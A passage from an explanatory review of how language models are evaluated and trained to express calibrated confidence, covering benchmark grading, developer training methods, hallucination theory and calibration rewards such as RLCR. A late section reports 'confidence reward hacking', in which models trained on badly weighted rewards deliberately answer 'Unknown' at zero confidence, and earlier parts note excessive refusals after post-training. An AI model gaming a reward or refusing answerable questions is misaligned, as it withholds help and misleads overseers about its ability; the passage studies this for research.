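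Mistakes in the answer key also add to the measured error, because they make a confident correct answer count as a confident mistake. Phan and colleagues reported a 15.4% rate of expert disagreement with the public set. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions and answers and found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74% to 45%.

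Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. If a model always gives 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and 100% when they are all correct. The objection is right, but a count of wrong answers contains no information about stated confidence, so a full account of a model's reliability needs both measures.

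Calibration error has received less attention than accuracy, even where both are available. Scale Labs calls it an important metric but ranks models on its leaderboard by accuracy. The published calibration errors come from the exam's organizers and other researchers, not from the developers' own honesty tests.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists Humanity's Last Exam among its capability tests. Its honesty chapter uses three other question sets and again reports counts of correct, incorrect and unsure answers. The sets were 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA-Verified (a revised version of OpenAI's test) and AA-Omniscience, which comes from the company Artificial Analysis and covers 42 economically relevant topics. Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet models to grade the answers.

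Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. With thinking, it gave more correct answers than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. Anthropic reports gains of 11 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified and 8.2% on AA-Omniscience. The system card shows most of the other values only in charts.

Thinking reduced the number of unsure answers on SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience, though Anthropic saw no consistent trend across all three sets. Opus 4.5 gave about as many wrong answers as earlier models on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience, and more on SimpleQA-Verified. Whether it became more reliable on SimpleQA-Verified therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If wrong answers had risen by 4 points alongside the 11-point gain in correct answers, for instance, the score would have improved only at a penalty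 below 2.75, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 73%. Anthropic describes the ideal as the most correct and the fewest incorrect answers, which doesn't settle cases where both rise. It concluded that its models were still far from free of factual hallucinations when they had no external tools.

The same chapter includes a test of false premises. Anthropic asks the model directly whether, for example, an invented scientific hypothesis is real, and then asks a question that takes the hypothesis for granted. The model counts as dishonest if it rejects the hypothesis when asked directly but goes along with it in the second question. A model that wrongly accepts the hypothesis both times counts as honest because it is consistent. This is a reasonable definition of honesty, but it lets a confidently mistaken model pass. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of dishonesty, so low that Anthropic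 considered the test nearly saturated.

### Gains and losses

Counting wrong answers and abstentions was partly an improvement on calibration curves. OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 covered only the letters of multiple-choice answers. The counts cover open questions and are based on the text that people read. Outsiders can also produce them for any model they can query, as OpenAI did when it tested Claude on SimpleQA.

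But these counts ignore how much doubt a model expresses. Under SimpleQA's rules, a model that says "probably 1987, but check" when it is 60% sure gets the same grade as one that states the year flatly, even though the hedge is useful to the user. Anthropic noted in the Claude 3 card that wrong information with explicit hedging may be acceptable. If developers train against such counts, they give models an incentive to either answer firmly or refuse, and none to express partial confidence.

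The larger loss, given what the GPT-4 report had shown, is the comparison between a model before and after post-training. Neither the Claude cards' factual tests nor the SimpleQA paper includes base models. In the closest experiment in the Claude 3 card, crowdworkers tried to get models to say false things. Anthropic included a "helpful-only" model trained without the company's honesty and harmlessness interventions. That model was built on an older Claude base and had been through other post-training, so the experiment can't show what post-training as a whole did to calibration.

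There are practical reasons to leave base models out. A base model does not consistently say "I don't know", so its abstention count would mean little. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final letter also depends on that reasoning, which makes a chart like GPT-4's harder to interpret. SimpleQA's repeated sampling avoids most of these problems, though. A base model can answer a short question 100 times if the prompt contains a few solved examples, and researchers can compare the frequency of its answers with their accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues did much the same with open models in 2025. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can run that comparison on GPT and Claude models, because the base versions are not public.

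## How developers say they train models to admit uncertainty

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all described some of how they train models to admit uncertainty. A few of the descriptions include steps that another team could repeat, at least in outline. In the rest, the developers state an aim or report a better score without saying what produced it.

### GPT-4: flagged answers and synthetic corrections

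In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI treated two kinds of hallucination separately. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as a wrong date for a battle. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the model is given a text, such as an article to summarize, and adds something the text does not contain.

To reduce open-domain errors, OpenAI collected real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, added further labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on this data. The system card does not give the amount of data or the labellers' instructions.

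The procedure against closed-domain errors is specific enough to repeat. OpenAI had GPT-4 write the training data itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer and lists every hallucination it finds. If it finds none, there is nothing to correct.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the listed hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds nothing, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewritten answer as a comparison pair. If it finds something, the process repeats, up to five times.

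OpenAI added these pairs to the reward model's training data, with the rewritten answer marked as the better one. The reward model then scores unsupported additions lower, and reinforcement learning trains GPT-4 to avoid them. The method suits closed-domain errors because the prompt contains the evidence. On an open question, GPT-4 could check its answer only against the same memory that produced the mistake, which is probably why OpenAI turned to users and labellers for those.

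Using one model as both writer and checker can leave errors in the preferred answers. If an answer contains two fabrications and GPT-4 detects only one, the rewritten answer omits that one, passes the second check, and enters the data as the preferred answer with the other fabrication still in it. The pair still favors the better answer, but it doesn't train the reward model to recognize errors that GPT-4 can't detect.

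OpenAI reported that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so this gain is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 invents details in a summary. In the main report, OpenAI also said that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal factuality tests, but the two models differ in much more than post-training. Neither figure isolates the effect of either procedure.

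The procedures also did not directly teach GPT-4 to say how sure it was. The comparison pairs rewarded the model equally for correcting a hallucinated claim, dropping it or admitting ignorance. The post-training that included these steps produced excessive hedging and refusals, which OpenAI had to correct, and left the model's answer probabilities much less accurate than the base model's.

### Llama 3: refusals for what the model gets wrong

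*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 family, describes a procedure for training a model to abstain. Meta's guiding principle was that post-training should teach a model to know what it knows rather than add knowledge. A 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives some support for this principle. It found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can reduce hallucination at first but increase it later.

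The Llama 3 procedure works as follows:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the snippet.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training example.

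Because the question comes from the pre-training data, the model was trained on the answer at least once, so the procedure finds facts that the model failed to retain. Meta also collected a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics, because the pre-training text on those topics is often contradictory or wrong.

The sampling step resembles Anthropic's training of P(IK), but Anthropic trained the model to output the share of its answers that was right, while Meta's data contains only a refusal or no refusal. Much therefore depends on what "consistently" means, and Meta gives no number. If it meant that all of ten samples were wrong, a question the model gets right 5% of the time would yield a refusal about 60% of the time, and one it gets right 20% of the time would yield a refusal only about 11% of the time. Such a rule would teach the model to decline questions it almost always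 gets wrong and leave its behaviour unchanged on questions it gets right 40% of the time.

Training on refusals can lead a model to decline questions it could have answered. Requiring repeated failure before teaching the model to refuse a question makes this less likely than turning every doubtful answer into a refusal. Meta didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without this step, so the size of the gain and the number of lost correct answers are unknown. In the multilingual study of overreliance, the finished Llama 3.1 models were still about equally accurate however confidently they worded their answers, which suggests that the training did not teach them to match their wording to their knowledge.

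### Anthropic: a stated aim and published results

In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes Claude's intended character and values, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to be transparent about its confidence and reasoning. This covers how firmly Claude words its answers as well as when it should abstain.

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, then compares pairs of answers to supply preference data. Anthropic says that Claude now uses the constitution to produce several kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. The constitution states calibration as an aim, but Anthropic's public descriptions don't explain how this training handles uncertainty, such as how a model should rank "probably 1987" against "1987" for calibration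 when it can't supply the correct date either.

Anthropic's announcements and model cards up to 2025 mostly give results, not training methods. For example, the Claude 2.1 announcement reported fewer false statements but didn't describe the training change that reduced them. The P(IK) method from 2022 is described in much more detail than any method in these releases, but Anthropic's researchers reported it as research on base models, not as a step in making Claude.

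### OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5 generation

OpenAI's own reports took a similar approach for two years after GPT-4. In April 2025, OpenAI published accuracy and hallucination rates for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. It attributed o4-mini's weaker PersonQA results to the model's size, saying that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more.

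The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 lists reducing factual errors as a focus of training but describes no specific data or reward for that purpose. It gives more detail on how OpenAI trained the model to admit when it could not complete a task. OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because a tool had stopped working, and rewarded it for admitting this. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. The older o3 still answered confidently about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

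Another team could try this, because the reward is easy to define. The developer broke the task on purpose, so it knows that "I can't do this" is the right reply. The reward is harder to define for factual questions, because whether a model should decline depends on its chance of being right, which nobody knows in advance.

OpenAI published a comparison of models on SimpleQA when it announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025. The model names are OpenAI's, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

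| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right among attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | −51 |

The older model is slightly more accurate, with two more correct answers per hundred questions, but it also gives 49 more wrong ones. It therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 of the credit for a correct one. At any realistic penalty, the newer model is much better.

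The model is still poor at choosing when to answer. It abstained on half the questions and got more than half of the rest wrong, so a program that always abstained would have a higher net score. OpenAI's stated policy, in its Model Spec, is that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. The SimpleQA figures show a large move in that direction, but the announcement uses them to illustrate how to score models and does not present them as the result of a described training method.

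### Why a calibrated base model must make errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech give one explanation for why models make things up and another for why post-training hasn't stopped them.

A birthday illustrates the first explanation. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If a base model has read many sentences that give a date of birth but has never seen a certain person's, its most accurate prediction gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each date is right 1 time in 365, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet when it completes a sentence giving that person's birthday, it states a false date 364 times out of 365.

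To make this general, the researchers compare writing true statements with recognizing them. They divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They then build a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution, which they assume is free of errors, and half are errors chosen at random. Any base model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the model misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test statements (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

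$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

$\delta$ is a limited measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model and the training distribution each assign to the statements the model rates above the threshold.

In the birthday example, the bound is close to the true error rate. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates gives each one 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects the right date along with all the wrong ones and misclassifies half the test. Its $\delta$ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.45%, and the true rate is 99.73%.

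A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But if the training text always answers the question with a date, the model would put all its probability on a reply that never follows the question there, so its $\delta$ would be 1. A base model can avoid such errors only by departing from the distribution that pre-training teaches it to match.

The researchers also show why $\delta$ should be small after pre-training. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by $s$ and renormalize. The slope of the log loss at $s = 1$ equals $\delta$ in magnitude. So if $\delta$ isn't zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible model trained to minimize the loss should already have found it. Nakkiran and colleagues later made the same kind of argument with tilts.

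How often should a base model hallucinate? For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the answer is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. In full, with $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of facts seen once, the bound is

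$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99% in this idealized setting.

The correction terms make the guaranteed error rate lower than the short version suggests. With a million examples and 364 wrong dates, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a calibrated model. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%. The result also doesn't explain why models often invent references to books and articles, since publications tend to appear many times in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, and suggest that a neural network stores such facts less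 reliably than a database would.

### What the GPT-4 charts contribute to the argument

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's two GPT-4 calibration charts as evidence that training on log loss produces calibrated models and that reinforcement learning can undo the calibration. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues conclude from the theory that aligned models should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated.

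GPT-4 did not have to lose calibration to become more honest. The $\delta$ in the theorem compares a model's output with its training text, so a model that replies "I don't know" about an unfamiliar birthday can have a large $\delta$ and still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. If someone asks how likely 3 July is, it can answer 1 in 365. The charts also come from multiple-choice questions where one option is always right and "I don't know" is not offered. For that format, the researchers' theorem drops the calibration term, so a model cannot avoid errors by being miscalibrated.

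The charts support the claim that pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities, at least for four answer letters. They don't measure $\delta$, which concerns whole statements at a single threshold. The researchers say errors are unavoidable only for base models. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could therefore remove the errors in principle, so the researchers still have to explain why it hasn't.

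### Grading that rewards guessing

They attribute this to how developers and leaderboards grade models. When wrong answers aren't penalized, a model does best on average by always guessing. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by these scores, so by this explanation they keep selecting models that guess.

The researchers reviewed ten widely used tests that appear on popular leaderboards. Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

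The researchers conclude that one more hallucination test won't help much. They say a developer can use a single test to stop a model from opening its answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's score on any other test. But declining to guess lowers its score on nearly all of them.

### Stating the confidence target in the question

They propose adding an instruction to existing tests that tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident and states the penalty for a mistake, $t/(1-t)$ points. For $t = 75\%$, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version. Setting $t = 0$ amounts to telling the model to make its best guess.

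Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. The researchers add that the question should state the penalty, and that the main tests should include it, not only special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious graders want a model to be, and no single model can be best for every grader. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every setting by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty.

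The researchers call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several targets, without asking the model for a number. The Brier score amounts to grading at all penalties at once, so testing at several targets roughly measures the same thing through behaviour.

Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on all of SimpleQA with four frontier models from late 2025. They first asked the questions plainly, then applied a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table below gives the results in percent. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty, so they may be a point or two off.

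| Model | Plain question: right / wrong / abstained | With the safeguard: right / wrong / abstained | Right when told there is no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 46 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds or more of the wrong answers, but every model also lost some correct ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate by about 30. All four models look worse with the safeguard if only accuracy is measured, which is the barrier the researchers describe. The safeguard also takes more computation, because each question needs two answers and a comparison.

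The last column shows that three of the models scored almost the same whether or not the prompt told them to guess, so they were already guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 37% to 46% when told to guess. Without that instruction, it had declined to answer about a third of the questions. It got roughly a quarter of those right when it guessed, compared with 55% of the questions it had answered voluntarily. Its abstentions were therefore fairly well chosen, since even a modest penalty for wrong answers would erase nearly all of the gain. But users also missed about nine correct answers per hundred questions because of them. Anthropic's published counts don't include that number, which comes from comparing the same model under two instructions. In a similar test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini by default but more accurate when told how the scoring worked, so it had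 also known some answers that it didn't give.

When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, stating the penalty also changed behaviour, raising Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. But with confidence targets of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure, they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they chose to answer.

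### Objections to the argument

That last result points to the main weakness in the proposal. A visible penalty sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model must still estimate its own chance of being right, and these models overestimate it. Better grading removes a reason to guess but doesn't by itself correct the probabilities that post-training distorted, and preference training can distort them even when the reward is perfectly truthful.

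The account of incentives is also incomplete. Developers don't pursue accuracy alone, since OpenAI released a model that abstains on half of SimpleQA and scores lower than its predecessor. Accuracy tests are not the only source of pressure toward confident answers, because the reward models that Leng and colleagues examined preferred such answers whether or not they were right. The researchers have shown that guessing scores better than abstaining under ordinary grading, but their experiment involves no training, so it doesn't show whether changing the grading would change the models that developers train.

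Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard helped at every stated penalty, including zero, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. At zero, they replaced the safeguard with a different method that never abstains and picks the better of two answers, which gained one or two points. The original safeguard also improved every model's net score when the prompt did not mention the penalty. So for getting developers to adopt the safeguard, the penalty matters more than stating it in the prompt. Stating it is useful because it lets a tester see whether a model adjusts.

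Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target in a real prompt, so a model could learn to follow the instruction in tests and still bluff in ordinary conversation. They defend stating the target because the right penalty for a mistake differs by subject and user, and nobody could agree on an unstated one. A mistake about an elevator's capacity, for example, is more serious than one about what an acronym stands for. But people also need an assistant to judge which mistakes are serious, and a test that states the target doesn't measure that.

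Like SimpleQA's counts, the proposal gives no credit for partial confidence. The 2025 paper calls the grades of right, wrong and abstained a false trichotomy, but defends them as better than a false dichotomy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that leaderboards add a calibration column next to the main score, and that reviewers count its absence as a flaw in the method. They consider this compatible with changing the scoring. The column would measure the confidence a model attaches to its answers, which a stated target does not measure.

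## Rewards for accurate stated confidence

Telling a model the penalty for a mistake does not correct its estimate of how likely it is to be right, so several research groups have trained that estimate directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and a proper scoring rule sets the reward, which is highest on average when the stated confidence matches the model's true chance of being right.

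### The reward in RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Write $c$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ for the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The first term is the usual reward for a correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score of that one answer.

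Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. If it states a confidence of 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one loses 0.36, which averages 0.36. If it states 0.95, a correct answer earns almost 1 but a wrong one loses 0.90, and the average drops to about 0.24. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in both cases, so it would favor neither number.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q - p)^2$. It is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, the model doesn't have to trade accuracy for calibration. The PPO-C reward of Leng and colleagues, which favors stating 0% or 100%, lacks this property.

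RLCR calibrates only stated confidence. Its correctness term still encourages the model to concentrate on its best answer, so its token probabilities can become as extreme as before. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open-source method that applies the same idea to token probabilities. The model picks an option at random according to its probabilities, and the reward is $c$ minus the probability of that option, where $c$ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An option with 60% probability therefore gets a reward of 0.4 when it is correct and −0.6 when it is wrong. If it is correct 60% of the time, the average reward is zero and training leaves its probability unchanged. If it is correct less often, the average reward is negative and its probability falls.

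### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B base model with GRPO, without the KL penalty that usually keeps a model close to its starting point. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems.

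The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The "classifier" rows use a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The new tasks are five or six question sets from outside the training domain.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | | |
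| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
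| RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

After correctness-only training on HotpotQA, the model's accuracy and calibration error added up to 1, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. Both results are what one would expect if the model stated 100% confidence nearly every time. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence while lowering accuracy by less than one point on the trained tasks.

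The reward reduced error more than asking the model to reflect did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, and leaving the analysis out made its answers less than half as long.

The gains in discrimination were less clear. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for the correctness-only model's answer probabilities. On new tasks, RLCR's stated confidence scored higher, at 0.68 against 0.60. In mathematics, the separate classifier distinguished right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67), but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

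The warm-up in the last row of the table used only 500 examples, with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. It gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on new tasks below the base model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the trained model lost some of its knowledge.

They also acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks remained high. When they sampled the model repeatedly, it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, with the total exceeding 100%.

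In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If only one answer can be right, a further reward encourages the model to keep the total confidence at or below 100%. In their example, the model is given a patient's symptoms and assigns 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis.

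On a set of medical diagnosis questions, a list of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an ordinary RLCR model. The list also used about a third as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model. The method is therefore more suitable for a doctor who wants possibilities to test than for a user who wants one answer.

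### Averaging over penalties

The same reward can also be reached by starting from the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried using these targets directly in training. Each prompt included a random threshold $t$, and a wrong answer received the penalty that matched $t$.

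This didn't work. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong guesses weren't penalized. It was still overconfident at the strictest threshold. Wu and colleagues think that the varying thresholds made the reward too noisy for the model to learn one consistent strategy.

They then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state a confidence. They scored the model as if it answered at every threshold up to its stated confidence and abstained at every higher one. They scaled the scores so that no penalty became extreme, then averaged them over all thresholds. With every threshold weighted equally, this average is exactly the RLCR reward, which is based on the Brier score.

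Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, which had already been post-trained, on competition mathematics. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
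| Average over thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The small model became much better than the large ones at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though it solved far fewer problems. With only 100 problems, accuracy differences of a few points mean little. The comparison also favors the small model, which was trained to state its confidence on mathematics, while the commercial models were only prompted to do so.

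The skill partly carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model's calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. Its calibration error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but clearly higher than Grok 4's 0.307, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both.

The trained model also answered only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Its calibration error of 0.459 therefore implies an average stated confidence of about 50%. If it had stated 6% every time, that error would have been near zero. The model learned something general about which answers to doubt, but not how much to doubt them on an unfamiliar subject.

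Ordinary PPO training produces a confidence estimate as a by-product. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will receive. If the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the best prediction is the probability that the answer is correct. The critic had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.061, with no change to the reward. But its error on SimpleQA was 0.665, so it transferred worse than stated confidence did.

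Wu and colleagues also trained models to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, although they knew only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the step confidences can give a plausible total even when every step is overrated. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a poor solution. Using the lowest step confidence as the total worked better for individual steps, because the model could give a solution a low total only by assigning low confidence to at least one step. This version separated sound steps from faulty ones better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its calibration error on steps was about twice as high.

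### How models game a badly weighted reward

The correctness term in RLCR is essential because the Brier score alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. Without the term, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of at most −0.24, but it can get 0 by answering wrong on purpose and stating 0% confidence, since that confidence matches the outcome exactly.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and worked out which rewards prevent it. They write the reward as one function of confidence for correct answers, $f(q)$, and another for wrong answers, $g(q)$. A reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

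- confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one;
- the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right;
- the best achievable expected reward never falls as that chance rises.

If a reward meets the second condition, it can be tested for the third at a confidence near zero, where a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both earn 0. If developers double the weight of the Brier term, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so the model does better by giving up whenever its chance of being correct is below 50%. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss raises that threshold to about 65%, because the log loss has no upper limit on the penalty for confident mistakes.

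Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small open models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, grouped by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
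| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With either scoring rule alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset because the models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up when it is unlikely to be right.

Training may not find the strategy that the theory identifies as best. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy to practically zero, even on the easy questions. On another mathematics set it had almost no effect. Tan and colleagues do not settle when a model gives up entirely, selectively or not at all.

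A safe reward can also lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues' Brier-log hybrid gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1 - q)$ for a wrong one. Averaging the original exam penalties over all thresholds, without Wu and colleagues' rescaling, gives the same reward. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. Qwen2.5 3B learned to be well calibrated with the hybrid on one mathematics set, but its accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% with the correctness-only reward and 51.1% with RLCR's.

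The choice of reward also determines how heavily training penalizes each kind of error. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so a model that states 0.8 or 0.4 when its true probability of being correct is 0.6 receives the same penalty. Other safe rewards penalize one error more than the other, and the models generally leaned towards the less penalized error, as the theory predicted. A developer of a medical system could therefore choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

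### The accuracy cost and RL-ARC

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that RLCR reduced accuracy more than Damani and colleagues had found. They trained three models on the same collection of mathematics problems used for RLCR and tested them on six mathematics sets, including recent competition problems, and six sets of other questions.

| Model and training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
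|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
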